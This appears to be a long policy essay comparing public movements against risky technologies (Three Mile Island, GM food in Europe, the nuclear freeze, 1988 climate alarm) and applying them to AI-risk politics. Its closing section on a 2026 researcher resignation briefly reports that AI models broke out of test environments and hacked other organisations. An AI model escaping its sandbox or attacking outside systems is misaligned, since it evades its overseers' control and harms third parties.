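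The credibility of nuclear critics could also calm people. In 1980, the NRC wanted to release radioactive gas from the damaged building, and furious residents shouted down its staff at public meetings. The governor asked the Union of Concerned Scientists for advice. The group reported that the release would not be a serious radiation hazard. The governor then supported the plan, and the release went ahead with little trouble.

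The movement was less united about the remedy. Ralph Nader, the best-known critic, wanted to close every plant, while the Union of Concerned Scientists had favoured strict limits and a gradual phase-out. The reforms that passed most easily, better training and inspection, were ones the industry could accept. Building stopped without a national ban, largely because electricity companies no longer wanted new reactors. If an AI accident happened during a boom in demand, companies would oppose a halt to development much more strongly, since they would have far more to lose.

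## Why did Europe turn against genetically modified food without a disaster?

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) food had no accident to point to, unlike anti-nuclear campaigners. A GM crop is one whose genes scientists have altered directly, for example by adding a bacterial gene that makes the plant poisonous to certain insects. No one has confirmed a death from eating one. Yet between 1996 and 2004, European supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, governments stopped approving new GM crops, and the European Union (EU) passed some of the world's strictest rules on them. Mad cow disease, a disaster in another part of the food system, had some of the effect that a GM accident would have had.

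### From mad cow disease to the new laws

Mad cow disease, or BSE, destroys the brains of cattle. It spread through British herds in the 1980s because farmers gave them feed containing the remains of other cattle. For years, ministers insisted that British beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. On 20 March 1996, the government admitted that BSE was the most likely cause of a new, fatal brain disease in ten people. The human disease eventually killed nearly 180 people in Britain.

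Two weeks after the admission, the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved imports of a soybean that the American company Monsanto had modified to survive its weedkiller, Roundup. The first shipments arrived that autumn. Exporters had mixed the GM beans with ordinary ones, and soya was in thousands of processed foods, so shoppers could not tell which products contained GM soya. In January 1997, the Commission also approved an insect-resistant maize, although only one of the fifteen member states, France, supported it. Austria and Luxembourg soon banned the maize, and in April more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering.

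Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in the same months. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) describes how press coverage moved within three days from the sheep's medical uses to eugenics and designer babies. *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (Bernauer, 2003) reports that most analysts treat 1996–97 as the turning point.

In August 1998, Árpád Pusztai, a scientist at a Scottish research institute, said on television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats and weakened their immune systems. The potatoes were experimental and not on sale. His institute suspended him and did not renew his contract. The Royal Society, Britain's science academy, later judged the study too flawed to support any conclusion, but by then many people believed that the authorities had silenced a whistle-blower.

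In February 1999, a group of scientists publicly defended Pusztai, and several newspapers, including the Daily Mail and the Independent on Sunday, began campaigns against "Frankenstein food". Prime Minister Tony Blair said he was happy to eat GM food, and the Daily Mirror portrayed him as Frankenstein's monster. The Conservative opposition called for a delay in commercial planting. By the end of April, the largest supermarkets and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé were removing GM ingredients or had promised to.

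The EU approved its last GM crop of the decade in 1998. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block further approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. People called this a de facto moratorium because no law imposed it. It lasted until May 2004, when the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn.

By then, the EU had replaced its old rules. A 2001 directive limited approvals to ten years at a time and required companies to monitor their crops after planting. Two 2003 regulations gave the scientific assessment to the new European Food Safety Authority and required a label on any food with an ingredient that was more than 0.9% GM. The labelling rule covered refined oil, in which no test could find altered genes, but not meat, milk or eggs from animals raised on GM feed.

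### What the polls show

Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, asked people whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Gaskell's team looked only at the "decided public", people who answered all four questions in one of three common patterns. Opponents made up 39% of this group in 1996, 53% in 1999 and 58% in 2005.

Only about half of the people surveyed clearly supported or opposed GM food, and the rest gave mixed or incomplete answers. Between 1996 and 1999, opponents rose from 20% to 24% of all respondents, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%. Europe therefore turned against GM food more because support fell than because opposition grew, and the campaigners won while only about a quarter of people fully shared their view.

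The table shows the percentage of the decided public in selected countries who expressed support. The figures come from *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006).

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 80 | 70 | 74 | 74 |
| Portugal | 72 | 55 | 68 | 65 |
| United Kingdom | 67 | 47 | 63 | 48 |
| Germany | 56 | 49 | 48 | 30 |
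| France | 54 | 35 | 30 | 29 |
| Greece | 49 | 19 | 24 | 12 |
| Austria | 31 | 30 | 47 | 25 |

British support had almost recovered by 2002, but the supermarkets did not bring GM products back. Support then fell again across much of the EU after the 2001 directive, which Gaskell and colleagues say did little to calm people.

Europeans turned against GM food but not against technology in general. The share who expected biotechnology to improve their lives fell from 50% in 1991 to 41% in 1999, but recovered to 52% in 2005, when GM food was less popular than ever. Among people who had made up their minds, large majorities supported genetic testing and GM medicines throughout.

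### How much did mad cow disease matter?

The 1996 survey took place in the autumn, more than six months after the British government's admission, so the fall in support by 1999 cannot have been an immediate reaction to BSE. If BSE contributed, it did so by changing how people responded to later events.

Gaskell found some evidence for this. In 1999, Europeans were roughly neutral about growing GM crops but clearly opposed to GM food. He suggested that BSE and other food scares had made people more sensitive about what they ate. People in his focus groups reacted to the supermarkets' withdrawal of GM products by saying, "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us," applying to soya a complaint that fairly described BSE.

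David Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) treats Europe's turn against GM food as part of a wider reversal. Until about 1990, the United States usually regulated new health and environmental risks more strictly than Europe did, as it had with spray cans. Europe then became stricter, partly because failures such as BSE convinced voters and politicians that regulators had been too slow to act. *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* likewise argues that a wider crisis gave opponents of GM food more authority, because they could link the technology's novelty to demands for openness and public participation.

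The effect of BSE looks smaller when countries are compared. Britain had almost all the human victims and most of the infected cattle, yet in 1999 its opposition to GM food was near the European average, at 53% of the decided public. Opposition was 81% in Greece and 70% in Austria, neither of which had yet found BSE in its cattle, and 45% in Portugal, which had one of the worst outbreaks outside Britain. The anti-GM movement was also older than the BSE scare. *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (Schurman and Munro, 2006) traces it back thirty years, to the United States.

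BSE probably did the most to discredit official reassurance. A government defending GM food in 1999 had to say that experts had checked it and found no danger, which is what British ministers had said about beef. A failure in another field can therefore partly substitute for a disaster, but only if the new technology is itself controversial. BSE also does not explain why some countries were hostile to GM food from the start.

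### Nothing in it for the shopper

The first GM crops helped farmers control weeds and insects, but they did not make food tastier or healthier, and they hardly made it cheaper. Bernauer cites an estimate that if every soya farmer in the world switched to GM seed, the price of soybeans would fall by 1.7%. If soya accounted for a tenth of the cost of a £3 ready meal, the saving would be about half a penny.

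People will accept a risk if they get something for it, but when a product has no obvious benefit, even a very small risk is reason enough to refuse it. In the 1999 survey, 47% of the decided public thought GM medicines were risky but still wanted them encouraged, while only 25% thought the same of GM food.

One early GM product did offer shoppers a benefit. In 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling a purée made from GM tomatoes. It was prominently labelled and about 18% cheaper by weight than the ordinary purée beside it, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*. The chains dropped it after the public mood turned against GM food. The purée suggests that many shoppers had no fixed objection to GM food when they could see what it was and save money, though it was on sale before the worst of the controversy.

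The industry had paid little attention to shoppers. Companies concentrated on farmers, regulators and Wall Street investors, according to Messer's review of *Fighting for the Future of Food*, a 2010 book by Rachel Schurman and William Munro. Schurman and Munro thought the result might have been different if the companies had been less arrogant. Monsanto was an easy target because it was large, American and openly ambitious, and was selling Europeans something they had not asked for.

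### Shops and governments that could say no

Campaigners could succeed without persuading most voters, because a few supermarket chains controlled much of the food that Europeans bought. *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (Schurman, 2004) calls the structure of the industry a primary reason for the movement's success. British supermarkets sold many products under their own names, so they took the blame for the ingredients and could order suppliers to change them. Non-GM soya was still available, especially from Brazil, which had not yet legalised GM varieties.

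Iceland, a small frozen-food chain, moved first, promising in March 1998 to remove GM ingredients from its own products by 1 May. Iceland's founder describes the decision as very much his own in GMWatch's *GM food was "foisted on consumers"*. Gaskell reports that larger chains followed mainly to protect their competitive position, not because they thought the food was unsafe. Removing GM soya would annoy almost nobody, but a chain that kept it might lose customers to a rival.

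A small minority was enough to create this pressure. Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded the change, but when peers asked how many, the company said a rather small percentage. Even fewer were asking for GM food. The policy persisted. According to The Retail Bulletin's *UK supermarkets will block GM foods* (2003), the British Retail Consortium told the government that year that shops would not stock GM food because customers would not buy it. The consortium gave The Independent much the same answer in 2009.

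The withdrawals also broke up the industry's political alliance. Bernauer and Meins (2003), in *Technological revolution meets policy and the market*, argue that the EU adopted strict rules because public outrage strengthened campaign groups, those groups could influence policy at many levels, and producers were divided. Once a supermarket had promised to sell no GM food, it had little reason to help Monsanto resist a labelling law.

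EU voting rules allowed the five governments that declared the moratorium to stop member states from approving new crops. At the time, approval needed 62 of the member states' 87 votes. The five governments had 30, which left at most 57 in favour. The Commission could still have approved crops when governments were deadlocked, as it had with the maize in 1997, but it chose not to confront them again.

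National bans also made the EU's common rules stricter, a process that Bernauer calls "ratcheting up". If Austria refused a crop that Spain accepted, food could no longer move freely between them, which threatened the single market. Austria would not relax its rules, because its voters supported them. Governments that favoured GM crops cared more about keeping the market open than about the crops, so they repeatedly accepted stricter rules across the EU.

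### Why the United States did not follow

Americans were eating the same soya and maize, also without labels. They even had something closer to an accident than Europe did. In 2000, campaigners found taco shells containing StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animals because it might cause allergies. Companies recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists tested people who had reported reactions and found no evidence that StarLink was the cause. Bernauer says the affair caused some divisions in the industry's alliance, but they were too small to threaten it.

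Americans viewed GM food more favourably, but the gap was not enormous. In 2005, 61% approved of it, compared with 45% of Europeans. *Worlds Apart?* (1999), by Gaskell, Martin Bauer and colleagues, looked for the causes in press coverage, the history of regulation and trust in the authorities. By the time Europeans were arguing about the first shipments, the United States had settled its rules and its farmers were planting millions of acres.

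Canada shows that public opinion was not enough to decide policy. In 2005, on a scale from 0 to 10, Canadians rated the risk of GM food at 6.08, close to the European rating of 6.11 and above the American rating of 5.30. Canadians and Europeans also had equally little confidence in how their governments regulated it. But Canada grew GM crops on a large scale and did not require labels. A government can therefore ignore this much unease for years, though these figures date from after the policies had diverged and cannot show what Canadians thought in 1998.

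Europe and North America differed more in their industries and institutions than in public opinion. In North America, farmers, food companies and biotechnology firms mostly stayed on the same side because all had already invested in GM crops. In the United States, three federal bodies made the decisions, and states had little power to set stricter rules. *Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) concludes that the British movement effectively closed its national market, while the similar American movement had a negligible impact.

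American campaigners benefited somewhat from Europe's rejection. Monsanto dropped its GM potatoes and never brought its GM wheat to market, because food companies, restaurants and eventually farmers feared losing customers at home and abroad. Congress passed a national labelling law for GM food in 2016.

### Was the policy any good?

The evidence on safety favors critics of Europe's opposition to GM food. In 2010, the European Commission reviewed 25 years of EU-funded research by more than 500 independent groups and concluded that GM crops are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. The US National Academies reached a similar conclusion in 2016 about the health effects of the GM crops then on sale. These reviews cannot guarantee that every future GM crop will be safe, but they give no reason to treat GM food as especially dangerous.

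The policy also did harm. CORDIS's *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU* reports the Commission's warning that "unjustified fears and prejudice" were driving companies away. Bernauer estimated that American exporters were losing several hundred million dollars a year, although Europeans probably bore most of the overall cost. Some of the people harmed had no vote in Europe. Many poor countries refused help with GM crops because they feared losing European customers, and in 2002 Zambia rejected American GM maize during a severe food shortage.

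In 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina filed complaints against the EU at the World Trade Organization. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not strike down the new laws or decide whether GM food was safe.

Defenders reply that most of this evidence did not exist in 1998, and that caution is reasonable when a product offers the buyer nothing. Some of the environmental worries proved correct. British farm trials published in 2003 found that fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and fewer insects of some kinds than conventional fields, because the weedkiller worked so well, though GM maize fields had more. Defenders also argue that people have a right to know what they are eating and to refuse it for any reason, including a moral one.

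The argument from consumer choice is partly right. In 1996, shoppers had no way to avoid GM soya, and labels gave them one. But manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid the label, so people who would have bought GM food lost the option. The rules were also inconsistent, since Europe kept importing large amounts of GM soya for animals whose meat carried no GM label. The democratic case is also weaker than it looks, because in the 2005 survey six in ten Europeans wanted experts to decide about technology based on scientific evidence.

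Labelling was a reasonable response to a justified complaint. The moratorium is much harder to defend, because governments refused to decide on applications for almost five years, regardless of the evidence on each crop.

### The new rules of 2026

The EU has now relaxed part of this system. New genomic techniques, such as gene editing, can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2018, the EU's highest court ruled that plants made this way fell under the GM laws. On 17 June 2026, the European Parliament gave final approval to separate rules for these plants, described in its *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). National governments had already agreed to the rules, according to News.at's *EU-Parlament stimmt über Lockerungen für Neue Gentechnik ab* (2026).

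Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional plants. Those with more complex changes will stay under the GM laws, as will any that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides, the two traits that started the controversy. The rules will apply from mid-2028 at the earliest, two years after they enter into force. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports support from 30 farming and food organisations, which suggests that producers are more united than they were in 1999. Opponents said Parliament had "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders", according to EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026).

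Europeans now give the subject less weight. In Eurobarometer's *Food safety* (2025), only 6% of respondents mentioned genetic modification when asked an open question about what worried them about food. When they picked up to five concerns from the topics they had heard of, 25% chose GM ingredients and 9% chose newer methods such as genome editing. Some in the industry contrast similar recent figures with the 66% who were worried in 2010. GMWatch, a campaign group, rightly objects to the comparison, since the 2010 survey asked about each danger separately. People may be nearly as uneasy about GM food as before but think about it much less, and its low salience gave politicians room to loosen the rules.

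### How GM food scores on the six conditions

| Condition | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Visible event | No, but BSE partly took its place | Partly: the StarLink recall, with no proven harm |
| Simple causal story | Partly: easy to tell, but most scientists disagreed | Partly: the same story |
| Someone to blame | Yes: Monsanto and distrusted regulators | Partly: Monsanto, but regulators kept more trust |
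| Ready remedy | Yes: ordinary soya, labels and bans | Partly: labels, but farmers had already switched |
| Entrepreneur with a motive | Yes: campaign groups, newspapers, Iceland and several governments | Partly: campaign groups with little access |
| Weak or divided opponents | Yes: shops and food companies abandoned the biotechnology firms | No: the industry stayed united |

The largest difference, shown in the last row, is that the European industry divided without any accident involving GM food, while even a recall did not divide the American industry. Like the ozone layer, GM food became a public cause in Europe without deciding national elections. Shoppers and governments changed the market before the new laws took effect.

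Distrust of technology firms could play the part in AI politics that BSE played in the politics of GM food. But AI companies have an advantage Monsanto lacked, because many of their users can see what they gain. The European surveys suggest that these users may want more AI even if they agree it is risky. Campaigners would also need an equivalent of the supermarkets, meaning a few large buyers who can switch to something else at little cost and fear losing customers if they don't.

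## Can a catastrophe that has not happened mobilise a mass public?

In the early 1980s, millions of Americans signed petitions, marched and voted for a halt to the nuclear arms race, although no country had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The nuclear freeze movement is probably the closest precedent for a mass campaign about AI catastrophic risk, because its supporters feared a disaster that could kill hundreds of millions of people. It became a national force in about two years but had lost most of the public's attention by 1985.

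The comparison with nuclear weapons has one large weakness. Campaigners on AI have to persuade people that the danger exists, whereas Americans had seen photographs of Hiroshima and films of test explosions and already knew that the weapons worked.

### A demand that fit in one sentence

Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed the nuclear freeze to American peace groups in December 1979. Many of them wanted the United States to unilaterally stop making nuclear weapons. Forsberg told them that if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you", according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, asked both countries to adopt "an immediate, mutual freeze" on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that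 carry them.

In Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, Forsberg explained that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral" to involve people. A bilateral nuclear freeze answered the obvious objection about the Russians, and voters could support it without understanding missile accuracy. The name mattered too, and an organiser of the first local vote recalled in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* that activists had called it a "moratorium" until they found a better word.

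Critics thought the simplicity of the nuclear freeze proposal was misleading. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called the freeze "a false answer" to real problems, and others argued that it would preserve Soviet advantages.

### Why the movement grew without an explosion

The size of the danger does not explain when people protest. The sociologist David Meyer points out in *Peace Protest and Policy* (1993) that protest against nuclear weapons rose and fell sharply over four decades while American nuclear policy stayed fairly stable. In *How to Save the World*, he attributes the peaks mainly to political changes. Experts who expect to lose an argument inside government turn to the public for help, much as Schattschneider's model predicts.

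Arms control was failing by 1980. The Senate had not ratified the latest treaty with the Soviet Union, and Ronald Reagan, who had opposed it, was running for president on a promise to rebuild the armed forces. In October 1981, as president, he said that a nuclear war limited to Europe was possible. The press later reported a leaked plan for winning a long nuclear war. Officials had in effect told the public that the government was considering fighting a nuclear war.

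Such talk increased a fear that already existed. Meyer (1993), in *Institutionalizing Dissent*, also stresses how easily challengers can enter American politics, and the freeze campaign had already entered local politics. In November 1980, on the day Reagan was elected, 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts voted for the freeze. In a June 1981 Gallup poll, 47% thought a nuclear war with the Soviet Union was likely within ten years, according to *The SDI* (Santese, 2023), a chapter on the movement and Reagan's missile defence plan.

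Professional groups made the danger of nuclear war concrete. Physicians for Social Responsibility held public talks about what a bomb would do to the audience's own city, and how few doctors and hospital beds would remain. Doctors had authority on injury and death, and their political motives were less obvious than those of peace activists. Churches and unions then brought in members who would not have joined a peace group.

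The US national press treated nuclear protest as mainly European until politicians took up the issue. On 10 March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, presented a nuclear freeze resolution. Santese finds that the resolution ended the media's indifference and pushed the White House to organise a response.

### From town meetings to Congress

The Arms Control Association's *Freeze!* estimates that about 750,000 people marched in New York on 12 June 1982, while Wittner says nearly a million did. That autumn, the nuclear freeze was on the ballot in ten states, and all but Arizona approved it. About 60% of voters across the state and local ballots voted yes, but only 52% did in California, where Reagan had campaigned against it.

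These votes were not binding, and Congress was harder to win over. In August 1982, the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 to 202. After Democratic gains in the midterms, it passed one in May 1983 by 278 to 149. Forsberg had asked for an immediate freeze, but the Kennedy–Hatfield text asked the two governments to "decide when and how" to achieve one. The 1983 version also let the freeze lapse if arms reductions did not follow. Three weeks after passing it, the House approved money for the MX, a new long-range missile. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected the freeze.

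The freeze movement came closer to creating a mass political issue than the American campaigns on ozone or GM food. It clearly passed the test of participation, and the parties competed over the freeze, which the Democrats put in their 1984 platform and Reagan attacked. Its effect on votes is doubtful. Support averaged 72% in 1983 polls, but Reagan won 49 states the next year against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, so many people who wanted one evidently voted on other issues.

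### What a television film did

On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Estimates of the audience range from over 80 million to about 100 million. Campaigners hoped it would turn the country against the arms race, and the administration feared that it would.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues ran random national telephone surveys before and after the television film *The Day After* on the evening it aired (*Before and after the day after*, 1986). They found that the film had not transformed views on weapons or nuclear war. They also checked communications to the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new campaign. The one surprise was a rise in support for Reagan. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986) surveyed parents the following night and found that the film had not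 been very upsetting overall.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects by asking different questions. They surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was on people's minds more, and they thought they were less likely to survive one and were less keen to. They also felt less able to help prevent it. Even so, more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

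Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched, so the publicity probably had an effect as well as the film. Other news may have contributed, since the Soviet Union walked out of missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. The studies are compatible, because a film can make people think about a danger without changing which policy they prefer, and most Americans already supported a freeze. Stating an intention also takes little effort, and Crossen and colleagues' evidence on what people did is less encouraging for campaigners.

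Reagan watched the film in advance. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that it helped to reverse his rhetoric and policy. Reagan's diary supports only part of this. He wrote that the film left him "greatly depressed", but in the same entry, as quoted by Mental Floss, he added that the country must do all it can "to have a deterrent". Supporters of the freeze and of the build-up could both take the film as support for their position.

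### Why the movement faded

Meyer thinks the government's response helps explain why the movement lost support. Downs's cycle omits that response and would suggest that people got bored or realised what they would have to give up for a solution. Meyer argues that people join a mass movement when officials seem reckless and closed to argument. Once officials open negotiations and speak more carefully, moderate supporters conclude that someone is dealing with the problem, even if it remains unsolved. The simple demand then seems less urgent, and the coalition shrinks to committed activists who disagree about what to ask for next.

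In response to the anti-nuclear movement, Reagan began saying in April 1982 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In May, he proposed talks on reducing long-range weapons. In March 1983, he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for shooting down missiles, which he said could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Santese argues that his speech announcing it borrowed the movement's language. Activists thought the plan would speed up the arms race, but they found it hard to organise protests against a research project.

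American institutions helped absorb the movement too. Meyer argues that the many ways into American politics can also break a movement up, as moderates settle into lobbying, technical arguments replace the original demand, and radicals end up on the margins.

Boredom may also have contributed, because media coverage fell quickly after 1983. But Downs's stage of realising the cost doesn't fit well, because the freeze required very little of ordinary people. Public support hardly changed between 1982 and 1983. In Wlezien's terms, Reagan may have moved closer to worried voters' position without making them care less about nuclear war.

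### Did it change Reagan's policy?

The United States never adopted the freeze. It began deploying new missiles in Europe in late 1983. The 1987 treaty that removed them came after the movement had faded. George H. W. Bush later claimed that the government had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and succeeded through strength.

In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner argues the opposite, using interviews with Reagan's officials. Robert McFarlane, a national security adviser, recalled that the White House considered the freeze a threat to its weapons programme and to the 1984 election. To get money for missiles from Congress, he said, "you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name". This testimony is fairly persuasive because officials rarely like to credit protesters. But it is stronger evidence that they wanted to calm the public than that they wanted disarmament.

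Wittner also credits the movement with results that had other causes. In November 1981, Reagan proposed removing all medium-range missiles from Europe, when his administration was worried mainly about European protests. Congress cut back the MX partly because nobody could find an acceptable place to put it. The 1987 treaty needed a Soviet leader willing to sign, and Mikhail Gorbachev took power only in 1985. Wittner replies that Western peace activists influenced Gorbachev. That is plausible, but those activists belonged to a much wider movement than the American freeze.

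The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who took part in the protests as a student, makes a narrower claim in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018). He concludes that the freeze made the administration start talks earlier than it had intended, but that protesters had little influence over the details once negotiations began. His statistical study, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks during the Cold War. The timing also supports him, since Reagan proposed the talks two months after the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution and before completing the build-up he had considered a precondition.

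Knopf's version is the best supported. For AI, it implies that a mass movement could force a government to negotiate or regulate sooner, but officials and experts would still decide most of the content of the rules.

### The hot summer of 1988

Global warming had something closer to a visible event. In June 1988, during a severe drought and heatwave, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% confident that the world was getting warmer and that this was not a natural fluctuation. *Twenty Years of Public Opinion about Global Warming* (Nisbet and Myers, 2007) reports that the share of Americans who had heard of the greenhouse effect rose from 39% in 1986 to 58% in 1988. George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect".

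The attention did not last. In Gallup polls, the share who worried a great deal about global warming fell from 35% in 1989 to 24% in 1997. The drought ended, and news coverage shifted to war in the Gulf and a recession. Industry groups organised against limits on emissions. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but at American insistence it set no binding targets. Some results of the surge lasted, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the international scientific body that governments created in 1988.

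The table compares the two cases on the six conditions.

| Condition | Nuclear freeze, 1982 | Global warming, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible event | No, but alarming official statements | Partly: a heatwave that ended |
| Simple causal story | Mostly: more weapons, more danger, though experts disagreed | Partly: easy to confuse with ordinary weather |
| Someone to blame | Yes: both governments | Partly: energy companies, but also everyone who used fuel |
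| Ready remedy | Yes in outline: a mutual freeze | No: large cuts would be costly |
| Entrepreneur with a motive | Yes: Forsberg, doctors, churches and senators | Yes: Hansen, environmental groups and some senators |
| Weak or divided opponents | No: the president and the Senate majority | No: much of industry |

The nuclear freeze movement attracted far more participation than the climate movement did after the heat of 1988, even though no event had prompted it. Freeze supporters had a specific demand and a president to direct it at, while people alarmed by the heat had no equally simple proposal to vote for. Neither movement overcame strong opponents.

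### What psychology adds

People tend to neglect rare dangers when they learn from experience. In experiments, people who sample a gamble repeatedly usually give a rare outcome less weight than people who read its probability. Wulff and colleagues (2018) confirmed this in a large meta-analysis and found that it happens partly because a short run of trials often does not include the rare outcome. Flood insurance purchases show a similar pattern. Justin Gallagher (2014) found that Americans bought more flood insurance after a local flood, but that the effect disappeared within about nine years.

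The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through 35 years without one would still have been about 70%.

Availability, the tendency to judge an event as likelier when examples come easily to mind, also makes unseen risks seem less likely. In a 1978 study, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and underestimated deaths from common diseases. But people can believe in a catastrophe they have never experienced, as did the 47% who expected nuclear war in 1981. Lack of experience better explains why people stop thinking about a danger than why they would deny it.

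Dread helps explain why concern can still be high. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes surveys in which people rated many hazards. Those that seemed uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic scored high on dread, with nuclear weapons near the top. People wanted governments to regulate such hazards more strictly. Researchers have found similar patterns in many countries, though dread explains differences in concern between hazards better than differences between people. AI catastrophe has all these traits, which fits the large majorities who support safety standards but is weak evidence of how people will vote.

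People's concern rises surprisingly little as the number of victims grows. In a 1993 study by William Desvousges and colleagues, separate groups said what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Many later studies have found similar insensitivity to scale, which psychologists often call numbing. The better-known claim that people give much more to one named victim than to a statistical group has weaker support, and a large recent replication did not find the effect. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that most people did not see extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed almost everyone, unless the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term future. A campaign may therefore gain little by raising the predicted death toll from millions to billions.

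The sense that nothing can be done is a more serious obstacle to action. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 127 papers on frightening messages and found that they generally change attitudes and behaviour, and work better when they also tell people they can do something effective. Most of these studies concerned health, where a person can act alone. But Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw's 1983 study of the nuclear threat also linked activism to the belief that people could prevent a war. The freeze campaign's local votes made that belief easier to hold, because someone with no influence over Moscow or the White House could still help win a vote at a town meeting.

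## What kind of event would bring AI risk to a head?

Like the freeze movement, the surge of attention to AI in September 2026 began without a disaster. On 8 September, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon posted on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Two days later, the post had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026). In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed that their models had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations, but the news seems to have alarmed researchers much more than voters.

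### What Coxon said

Coxon had spent three years working on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports Coxon's argument that researchers at these companies can see the danger but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. Coxon thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

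In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He had left two months before his Anthropic shares vested, which made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied the same evening that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another senior researcher at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Within about two days, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually stresses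 competition with China, called the risk "scary as hell".

### Why did this warning spread?

Coxon's argument was old, and more senior people had already made it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least five prominent resignations or collective statements since then. The table compares Coxon's post with two earlier resignations and a letter that employees of several AI companies published in July 2026.

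| | Jan Leike, May 2024 | Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Employees' letter, July 2026 | Jacob Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Led a safety team at OpenAI | Worked on safeguards at Anthropic | More than 1,000 serving staff | Trained models at Anthropic |
| Views on X | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | – | Over 150 million in two days |
| Public opposition to data centres | Barely measured | Becoming a majority | Majority | Majority |
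| After the July incidents? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, so the 150 million views came from far fewer than 150 million people. Even so, Coxon's post had about 25 times as many views as Leike's. Coxon was the most junior of the three who resigned, so seniority cannot explain the difference.

Lichtenberg gives most weight to anger about data centres. Polls showed opinion turning against them in February and March 2026, and by September more than 70% of Americans opposed having one nearby. The public may have been readier to believe the worst of AI companies because it already disliked them. But nobody has shown that the people who objected to data centres also shared the post. Researchers could test this by checking whether the post spread faster in areas with a disputed data centre than in similar areas without one.

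The AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives the July incidents as the main explanation in his newsletter, Interconnects. He thinks these and some striking mathematical results had convinced people outside the industry that AI might concern them. He also points to preparation. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, and on the same day Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns of similar dangers, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast. Goertzel (2026) goes further in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, calling the launch "a well orchestrated media manipulation strategy". Lambert's version is more plausible, because he accepts that the coverage was coordinated but doubts anyone expected it to go so far. News of Hinton's resignation had also begun with an interview in a major newspaper.

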